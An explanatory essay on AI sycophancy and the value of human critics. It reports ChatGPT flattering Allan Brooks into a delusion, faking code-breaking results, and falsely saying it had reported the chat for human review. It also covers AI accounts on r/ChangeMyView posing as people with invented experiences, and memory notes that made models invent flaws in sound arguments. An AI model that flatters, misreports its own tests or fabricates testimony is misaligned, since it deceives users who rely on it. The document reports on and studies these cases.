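A more accurate assistant can also get worse ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used three sets of instructions to create different versions of GPT-5.4-mini, then compared them with the ordinary model. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and change its position only if the user gave it a good reason. The other two versions were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

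In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without pressure, the four versions did about equally well on general-knowledge questions, so the instructions had affected how easily pressure changed the model's answers rather than its general knowledge.

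Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy topics, including a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. After adjustment for other differences, people rated the objective version lower than the ordinary model on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. These differences were much larger than those in the three-week experiment. But the objective version still averaged between 3.6 and 3.8 on all three scales, which is above the midpoint.

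The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often. A developer may therefore lose little in ratings by not adding more flattery, but could lose some by removing what is already there.

People changed their opinions at similar rates with all four versions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary model. However, the evidence for a difference across the four versions was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added the most words, but their final emails were no better.

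Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but ratings in discussions of policy, where there was often no right answer, so this doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and its readiness to disagree, so they can't tell which one people disliked. If it was mostly the tone, a forum could be very strict without putting people off as long as it was polite, but politeness would help less if people disliked the disagreement itself.

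*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gives some reason to think that people accept disagreement when they also hear their own side. In its experiment, people talked to a chatbot before discussing a topic with each other. They gave an average trust rating of 5.49 to a chatbot that presented both sides, 5.17 to one that reinforced their view and 4.56 to one that opposed it. One participant distrusted the opposing chatbot because it resisted too little, adopting the participant's opinion after a single question.

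### Where did Stack Overflow's questions go?

Stack Overflow is a much larger example of people leaving a strict forum when an easier source of answers became available. Programmers asked 207,204 questions there in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which uses the site's public database.

| Period | New questions |
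|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably a little steeper. July 2026 had slightly more questions than June, which had 1,076, but one month's increase is not enough to show a recovery.

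Many programmers blame Stack Overflow's decline on its hostility. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which ran into an obstacle such as a closed question, no response or an unexplained negative score. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, long before ChatGPT. Hostility may well have contributed to that early decline, but the yearly total fell by only 39% in the six years to 2022 and then by 92% in the next three. For hostility to explain the faster drop, moderators would have had to become much harsher around the end of 2022, and there is no sign that they did.

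Duplicates probably contributed too. Stack Overflow closes questions that repeat earlier ones and sends the asker to the existing answer. The site has built up about 24 million questions, so a programmer with a common problem can often find the answer by searching, and a new question about it is more likely to be closed. This would reduce the number of new questions even if every member were polite. But it should happen gradually, so it fits the years before 2022 better than the years after.

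ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits the timing of the collapse. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* attributes the more recent losses to assistants built into code editors, which developers can use without visiting a website.

The kinds of questions that disappeared first also suggest that AI drew people away from Stack Overflow. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis by Neha Sharma and a colleague of about 9.3 million questions posted there from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. If people had been leaving mainly because of rudeness, they would have had no obvious reason to keep bringing their unusual problems. They probably asked ChatGPT about familiar problems and used the forum for those ChatGPT couldn't solve.

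That division of labour did not last. The reported increase implies that programmers were asking more than 40,000 of these new kinds of questions a month. By July 2026 the whole site was getting fewer questions a month than the increase alone. Better assistants are the most likely explanation for most of the fall since 2022, and hostility may have made people quicker to leave once they had an alternative. Researchers would need to compare Stack Overflow with a friendlier programming forum over the same years to separate the effects of better assistants and hostility.

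Most programmers who switched from Stack Overflow to an assistant wanted working code, not necessarily flattery, and they could run the assistant's answer to see whether it worked. Question counts also don't measure how many people still read the old answers. But programmers who asked a question on Stack Overflow sometimes got criticism they hadn't requested, such as a warning that the whole approach was unsafe, while someone who asks an assistant gets that warning only if the assistant offers it.

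### People who love their chatbots

Strangers are especially harsh towards people who treat a chatbot as a romantic partner or close friend. Many of these people gather on Reddit in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The group had about 27,000 members when *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,506 of its top-ranked posts, and more than 75,000 by the time of a later study.

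Pataranutaporn and colleagues used an AI model to label the posts. It classed 28.5% as seeking validation from the group and only 1.9% as warning others about risks. Many members wrote that they hid their relationship from family and friends. Some found the group through posts attacking it elsewhere on Reddit, and one was "SO shocked (and relieved)" to find similar people there.

The sample probably makes the group look more affirming than it is, because it consists of top-voted posts and members are unlikely to upvote posts that trouble them. The labels are also rough, since a second AI model that classified the same posts agreed only moderately with the first.

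Interviews give a better idea of what the hostility is like. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions. One had posted a screenshot of a conversation and deleted it within two hours, after commenters called the participant psychotic. The same person described receiving death and rape threats. Another participant, a therapist, said their own support group had called them "double-crazy".

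Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people for *Large Language Lovers* and found that they tended to prefer private or invitation-only groups because they expected more trolling and harassment in public ones. One interviewee told their adult children that the AI was for business. Even among companion users, those who wanted to discuss whether their chatbots showed signs of independent behaviour were often attacked on Reddit and told to "go touch grass".

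*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports similar secrecy among young adults. One of the 16 participants had several friends who strongly opposed AI. After they criticised the relationship, he stopped talking to his AI companion for a while, then went back because he was lonely. He now lies to his friends about it, so they probably think their criticism worked.

Eom and colleagues argue that stigma cuts people who use AI companions off from open discussion that could help them evaluate their experiences, and makes them more dependent on the companies that provide them and on groups of fellow users. If they are right, ridicule would drive away the people a critical forum is supposed to correct.

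### Does mockery cause the retreat?

The argument is plausible, but these studies can't establish it. The researchers recruited mostly through companion communities or studied posts in them. Like the chat logs from people harmed by chatbots, these samples mostly exclude people who accepted the criticism and quit.

Many participants also had reasons to look for affirmation before anyone mocked them. Those in Chen and Hiniker's study described loneliness, unsupportive families and breakups. People in that position might join a friendly group even if the rest of the internet were civil.

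Some members want technical help as well. In Lee and colleagues' analysis of 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, about a third concerned changes to the AI models and ways to cope with them. The researchers also surveyed 43 companion users about what influenced their relationships. Social circles came last, behind the users themselves, their companions, the AI companies and online communities. Interviewees found changes to the models more disruptive than public opinion. Mockery may be unpleasant but not the main influence on where these people spend their time.

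The criticism also made some people question what they were doing. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study had read comments saying that people use AI companions because nobody loves them. She felt ashamed and began to wonder whether what she was doing was okay. But participants who moved on from a companion usually mentioned other reasons: their exams had ended, they were seeing more of their friends, or they missed having someone who could go places with them. Of the seven people who broke up with a companion, five later returned.

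To find out whether mockery causes the retreat, researchers would have to follow companion users from before they first posted in public, then compare those who were ridiculed with similar users who weren't. No published study appears to have done this.

Companion users are also an imperfect guide to how people with a new theory of gravity would behave. A relationship with a chatbot is not a factual claim that a stranger can refute, though a user may hold false beliefs about the chatbot. Most of what these participants described was abuse that gave them nothing to check. Someone who leaves Reddit after a death threat has not refused criticism, and might have stayed for a strict but civil discussion.

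### Users who want less flattery

Many people object to their assistants' praise and go to forums to complain about it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with more than 11 million members. The posts came from the second half of 2025.

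Users there had several ways to check whether a chatbot was flattering them. One reported giving ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas to see whether it would object, and it supported all of them. Others gave the same prompt to rival models, pretended to be somebody else, or reworded questions to see whether the answers contradicted each other.

They also shared ways to reduce the flattery, such as telling the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning. One user recommended neutral questions, such as asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than saying that you felt ill after eating one and asking whether it is an allergen. The neutral question doesn't hint at the answer you expect, but it also leaves out the symptom, which the assistant might need to give a useful reply. Noshin and colleagues collected the advice but did not test whether it worked.

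The researchers estimated that about 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing flattery. About 9.5% expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 10% was positive about it or related behaviour. Some users valued affirmation during a mental health crisis or after an abusive relationship, and one compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some psychotherapists offer. The percentages are rough because the researchers counted keywords. People who are content with their assistant also have less reason to post about it.

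Users who discover that an assistant flattered them still don't know whether their idea was any good. One person was convinced that a project would succeed, then learned that ChatGPT praised everyone, lost all motivation and gave the project up. The praise was worthless as evidence, but that didn't make the project bad, and the user still needed somebody to assess it.

Some people do ask strangers to criticize ideas that a chatbot has approved, as the student with the ethical framework did on LessWrong. People like that student are willing to go to a critical forum, but the moderators refuse to publish their posts.

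r/ChatGPT may reach people whom forums like LessWrong don't, because its users can learn to distrust an assistant without first submitting their own ideas for judgement. Once they recognised the flattery, however, the users in Noshin and colleagues' study mostly changed their instructions, ignored the compliments, switched to another model or stopped using AI for personal matters. Asking other people to criticise their ideas was not among the main responses that the researchers identified.

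## What can human reviewers supply that another AI model cannot?

People who doubt their assistant can ask another one in a minute, without needing a stranger to read anything. The best-known delusional spiral ended roughly that way. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics. Answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini, finally convinced him that they hadn't. By then he had also asked many people, most of whom had encouraged or ignored him.

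### Whom Brooks asked

On May 6 Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The conversation moved on to physics and lasted about 300 hours over three weeks. ChatGPT called his idea of numbers that change over time revolutionary, named it "chronoarithmics", and said it could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. The New York Times analysed the transcript for *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025), which the news site DT Next republished.

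Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks also sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. His best friend wrote "You might be onto something!" and came to share the delusion. But his older brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks told ChatGPT, it replied that his brother hadn't seen what Brooks had seen and didn't need to believe him.

In mid-May, Brooks began sending experts and officials messages that ChatGPT had drafted. He is now suing OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) lists organisations he contacted, including the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the US standards institute, NIST.

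Only one person seems to have answered, and accounts of the reply differ. According to the Times, a mathematician at a US federal agency asked for proof that the method worked. Milton describes a cryptography expert who sent Brooks some puzzles to crack and then stopped responding. Either would have been a good test, because Brooks couldn't have used a false theory to decode a message whose contents only the critic knew. But ChatGPT had already been faking its code-breaking results, and Brooks couldn't tell they were fake.

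ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't replying because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He started checking the street for a black van. At first, the silence frightened him but didn't make him doubt the theory. It became harder to explain away when he wrote to dozens of junior researchers about a supposed message from aliens and none of them answered. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) also reports that he began to lose his certainty when nobody responded.

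None of these people belonged to a critical forum. Brooks posted on Reddit about his experience only after it was over, so we can't tell from his case how he would have reacted to a mathematics board, or whether its moderators would have approved his post.

### Two questions to Gemini

Brooks consulted Gemini twice, according to Milton. The first time, Gemini replied that the theory, if it worked, would be the product of "a mind operating on a level almost unprecedented in human history". The praise was conditional, but it comforted him for a while.

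On May 24 he opened a new chat. He had realised that his earlier questions were leading, so he described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For the next half hour he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until he could no longer deny that ChatGPT had made everything up.

The Times attributes Gemini's success to its seeing the whole story at once instead of helping to build it up. To see how likely other chatbots were to go along with Brooks, its reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash parts of the original conversation and had them write the next reply. Both affirmed the breakthrough, much as ChatGPT had. Brooks therefore needed to ask a neutral question of a model that hadn't seen the conversation, and switching to another company's model was not enough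 by itself.

Even that may not be the full explanation. By May 24 he had gone a week without hearing from experts, and his brother had warned him. He might have dismissed the same answer ten days earlier.

### A reality check in three steps

A LessWrong member called eggsyntax turned this sort of experience into a procedure in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). It is for people who think they have made a discovery with an AI's help:

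1. Give a written summary of the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, preferably from a new account, and at least with all memory and personalisation turned off. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
2. State a specific, measurable prediction, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, record the prediction publicly, and run the experiment.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the data and the model's assessment, and politely ask people for feedback.

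The first step includes a prompt that users can copy to ask the model whether the project is valid and new, whether its mathematics is correct, and whether it is real research or the work of someone who has been fooled. The model then writes an email to "the author". The prompt doesn't reveal that the user is the author, because models often validate work when they think it belongs to the user.

eggsyntax also warns against showing a critical answer to the original assistant. An assistant that has fooled someone once can probably do it again by explaining why the criticism is wrong. The new model may also start to flatter the user in a long discussion, once it can tell what they want. Brooks did go back to ChatGPT, and it worked out for him, but he also took each of ChatGPT's replies back to Gemini. Someone who stopped after ChatGPT's first rebuttal would have come away with the delusion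 intact.

Human reviewers come last in this procedure partly to save their time. Experts already receive more claimed breakthroughs than they can read. The first two steps should remove most of the false ones and make the remaining ideas quicker to judge.

One commenter objected that the second step makes science look like a series of arbitrary requirements. Scientists do plenty of useful work without a hypothesis or an experiment, and newcomers might feel that someone had invented the requirements to win an argument. The commenter thought a better test was whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the work needed to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would decide their own ideas were exceptions.

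The procedure may also make the model more likely to reject whatever it reads, because the prompt says that some people have been fooled. No published test appears to have measured how often the model rejects sound work when given this prompt, so the strength of its verdict as evidence is unknown. Its individual objections may still be worth checking.

### How much does a fresh start help?

The advice to turn off memory has good support. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from them. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't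 hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

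For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Someone who opens a new chat but leaves memory on may therefore get a more flattering answer than they expect. Long conversations about unrelated subjects also made Llama more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini by 9.

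Even with no history, the models sided with the user in 30% to 73% of cases. Some of those replies may reflect reasonable disagreement with Reddit, but a model without history is clearly not neutral. The users in these scenarios were also asking about their own conduct, so it was clear from the prompt which answer would please them.

Hiding the author should help with that. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave way mainly because a user had expressed an opinion, and that the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of that research, the models also agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) cites a similar result from Dubois and colleagues, who found less sycophancy when the user asked a question instead of making a statement. Li and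 colleagues' comparison of Reddit stories told by a stranger and by the user is consistent with these results.

Excessive praise also varies by subject. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), human raters found it in at most 2.8% of GPT-5.4's replies to questions in mathematics, chemistry and economics, but in 26.2% of its replies about whether a statement was profound and 49.6% of its replies about moral questions. So a user will probably get a straighter answer by asking whether an equation is right than whether a theory is important.

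The choice of second model can also matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test by researchers in New York and London in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow their escalation. Gemini had helped Brooks recognize his delusion, so a model that corrects one user may still encourage another's delusions.

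### Telling the model to be harsher

Many people try to fix flattery with an instruction, and a detailed one can help. The "objective" instructions that Naveed and Fain wrote made GPT-5.4-mini much better at keeping a correct answer under pressure. On survey questions about AI language research, the same instructions reduced how often the model agreed with the user's stated opinion from 71.7% to 54.8%.

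A brief instruction not to be sycophantic is less dependable. Bhalla and Gligorić gave six models debate questions followed by a hint about the answer, such as "It is probably not the case," and measured how much the hint changed the models' answers. Adding the instruction helped some models a little and made others worse, and it helped least when the user sounded most certain.

Making the model reason in five steps worked better. The model noted what the user seemed to believe, considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, worked out an answer from general knowledge, ignored the user's assumption, and gave its final answer. With ten worked examples, most models were hardly affected by the user's hint. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist hints, overcorrected and leaned further against the user. A user can try a rough version by opening two new chats, calling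 the same idea promising in one and doubtful in the other, and distrusting any part of the assessment that changes.

Feedback can also become too critical. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user told a Claude model about a setback, such as a failed exam, and complained that earlier feedback had been reassuring when it should have pointed out errors. The model could save a note about this for future sessions. In a new session with the note loaded, the model was asked to evaluate 40 sound arguments. Without a note, each of the five models tested found imaginary flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With a note, the figure rose to 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, 60% for Opus 4.7 and 65% for Sonnet 5. All five models also gave lower marks to fully correct olympiad proofs when they had a note.

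Without a note, Fable 5 caught about 81% of the faulty arguments in a separate set and wrongly faulted at most 4% of the sound ones. By a rough estimate from these and the earlier figures, it was at least 20 times as likely to criticize a faulty argument as a sound one without the note, but at most about 1.9 times as likely with it, even if it then caught every faulty argument. The user had asked for honest criticism, but the criticism they got was only weak evidence that the argument was faulty.

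A user's request for kindness during a difficult time had the opposite effect, raising the share of errors that Sonnet 4.6 missed in later mathematical work from 22% to 29%. Either kind of note could influence a review months later, even if the user has forgotten the conversation behind it.

AI reviewers also make mistakes when nobody has asked them to be harsh or kind. In one example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem, then changed its answer to 7 after a second model objected, citing a real theorem that didn't apply. The weakest reviewer in that experiment instead restated wrong solutions in polished language and approved them. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an AI reviewer caught nearly every error that researchers planted in diagrams of arguments, but it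 also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. Its verdict on about 6% of the diagrams changed across three runs of the same request.

### Proofs, calculations and research ideas

How much human reviewers can add depends on the task. For some proofs, the best checker is a small program rather than a person or a language model. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program then confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Flattery, bullying and fatigue don't affect the result.

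People still need to check that the theorem means what its author thinks it means, as they did when the AI system Aristotle solved an easier version of Erdős Problem 124. This may be the hardest part for an amateur, because a chatbot could write valid Lean code that proves something trivial and describe it as a breakthrough. But a volunteer who knows Lean only has to read the definitions and the final statement, which takes far less time than reading the proof.

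Chronoarithmics would have failed before reaching that point. The mathematician Terence Tao told the Times that the theory blurred precise mathematical terms with looser meanings of the same words. An author has to decide what a theory's terms mean before writing it in Lean, and one who can't do so learns that the theory is still too vague to check.

AI models are now very good at calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert up to about a day, and it got the right final answer to 49. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Few physics forums have members who could do better, and even fewer have members who would spend a day on a stranger's problem.

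Those problems were well defined, though, and solving a problem is different from noticing an error in someone else's solution. Even without misleading memory, Opus 4.7 missed about 16% of the faulty solutions in Liang and colleagues' tests. A user can avoid some of these misses by giving a fresh model only the problem and comparing its answer with their own.

Whole papers are harder to check. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors. It often overlooked numbers that didn't match or claims that reversed cause and effect, and it sometimes noted an error while reading but left it out of the review. It ran on a small model, so the strongest current models may do better.

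But human reviewers often miss errors too. In a 2008 experiment by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found, on average, fewer than three of the nine major errors planted in a paper.

Human experts seem to have a clearer advantage in judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which proposal was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the test included only judgements they felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. They scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

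With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% could easily be several points too high or too low, and is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, newer models can solve physics problems that most people can't, but show no sign of matching experts' judgement about what to work on. Whether an author's idea is promising is one of the questions that models answer least reliably.

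The human judges were also specialists who had talked their disagreements through. A random forum member is unlikely to match them.

### Do people make different mistakes?

The usual argument for human reviewers is that they are an independent check, because their errors have a different source from the assistant's. There is good evidence that AI models' errors are not independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

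Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors will get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, 12% will get past both. The second reviewer still helps, but leaves three times as many errors as an independent one would.

People don't always judge independently either. Four of Brooks's friends saw the same impressive screenshots and made the same mistake he did. None of them knew enough mathematics to notice that the proofs were empty. A cryptographer would have had different blind spots from both ChatGPT and the friends. Brooks needed someone with relevant knowledge who hadn't learned about the theory from ChatGPT.

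A human critic may also be less independent than they look. Someone who pastes a stranger's theory into a chatbot and posts the answer adds little that the author couldn't have got alone, and may even have used the same model as the author.

### Experience and experiments

People can also report their own experiences. A man in upstate New York, identified as James, believed that he was rescuing a conscious being from OpenAI and spent $900 on computer equipment to do it. He was still convinced when he came across the Times article about Brooks. He told Michigan Public that he recognised his own experience a few paragraphs in. He later joined the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people that Brooks had helped start.

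James could compare his story in detail with that of Brooks, who had heard the same kind of compliments, believed them, and later learned they were unfounded. A model could have given James the same facts about delusional spirals, but not that experience. The group also includes people who lost a partner or parent to a chatbot. James said that talking to them shows people who are still recovering where a spiral could lead "if I don't stop now".

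Forum members don't always have relevant experience. Many of the people judging marriages on r/AmITheAsshole have never been married. Someone who posts about a quarrel or a business plan can reasonably ask whether a critic has been through something similar.

Access to the physical world matters more for theories. ChatGPT suggested that Brooks build a levitation machine and sent him links to equipment. Anyone with a workshop could have tried building one. When ChatGPT ran tests itself, it began by writing real programs, made little progress, and then falsely reported success. Tao told the Times that language models asked to verify something with code will often "cheat like crazy".

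Human reviewers' advantage in running tests is partly temporary, because an AI agent can now run many tests without help. But the user also has to know that the test took place. If a stranger downloads the program, runs it on another computer and reports that it fails, the user has evidence that the original conversation can't produce.

### A reputation to lose and a refusal that lasts

A named expert's endorsement of a proof should carry more weight than a chatbot's, because only the expert will be embarrassed if the proof is false. Thomas Bloom's correction of the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems was persuasive partly because he would have looked foolish if he had been wrong about his own website.

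A reputation also gives experts a reason not to answer. They gain almost nothing by writing to a stranger about chronoarithmics, and they risk being drawn into a long argument or quoted misleadingly. The people best qualified to help Brooks therefore had the least reason to do so. An anonymous forum member risks less by replying, but also has less reason to be careful.

People with a duty to answer may not help either. Brooks wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff after he recognised the delusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole conversation. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler found most of the support staff's replies generic or misdirected, including advice about personalisation settings. ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks that it had reported the conversation for human review.

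The main difference between human reviewers and another AI model may be that a user can't change a person's answer by adjusting a setting. A user who dislikes a model's verdict can reword the question, start again or try other models until one agrees. Brooks got praise from Gemini with a leading question and could have stopped there. He had no such control over the researchers who ignored his message about aliens.

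James told Michigan Public that he values the support group for its disagreement and for replies that don't come right away. He had found it hard to have a conversation with any friction after using ChatGPT, which was "such a frictionless environment".

But a user can still leave a forum, look for a friendlier one or stop telling people. Brooks played down the theory to his brother after being told he was manic. A refusal without a reason is also easy to reinterpret, as in the case of the imagined surveillance. Such a refusal lasts longer than a chatbot's objection but gives the author much less useful information.

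### Is AI text testimony?

A forum short of reviewers could let AI models write the replies, but some people think this would remove what makes a reply valuable. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), LessWrong member TsviBT argues that readers care about the thinking that produced a text as well as its words, and that a language model's text doesn't have a person's thinking behind it.

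Human reviewers can report what they have seen first-hand. When a chemist writes that a reaction gets dangerously hot, readers learn that a particular person believes this, probably because they have seen it happen, and can ask what went wrong. The same sentence from a model may be just as true, but it isn't a first-hand report. LessWrong's moderators rely on a similar argument when they ask authors to mark AI-written passages.

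On the other side, eggsyntax argues that an idea's validity depends on its content and how well that matches the world, regardless of how it was produced. If a model correctly points out a division by zero in a proof, it has refuted the proof. The proof's author can check the line themselves, so they don't need to know whether anyone believes the objection.

Each argument is right about a different kind of comment. If the author can check an objection, it doesn't matter much who wrote it. But if a comment says "I worked on this for ten years and it always fails at scale", its value depends almost entirely on whether a real person had that experience. An AI's text can also become a kind of testimony if a person vouches for it after actually checking it. The EA Forum's failed disclosure policy suggests readers can't rely on such assurances.

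### How human are the forums?

Authors who go to a forum for human opinions can't be sure that the replies come from humans. In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for several months, posting more than 1,000 comments. Some accounts claimed invented experiences. One posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a model had first guessed the original poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their earlier posts.

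The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to earn a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, and that users had never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. The researchers decided not to publish the paper after the moderators and Reddit protested, so other scientists have had little chance to examine the comparison. Because deltas reward persuasion, an AI that can argue for anything would presumably earn some for false claims.

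The experiment supports both sides of the argument about testimony. Many posters evidently found the AI's arguments useful, but those who changed their minds because of an invented trauma had relied on false evidence that they had no way to check.

Nobody has a reliable count of AI-written comments on critical forums. For a partial comparison, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that detectors flagged about 5% of English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024, at a threshold that flagged 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The share may be quite different today, and comments are harder to classify than articles because they are shorter.

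An author is more likely to reach a person by looking for critics who use their real names or whose accounts have a long record from before late 2022, though an old account can also start posting AI text. The author can also ask for specifics. Someone who says an experiment failed should be able to describe the equipment, the result and what they tried next. A model can invent those details too, but the author can check them by repeating the experiment or asking someone else who has done it.
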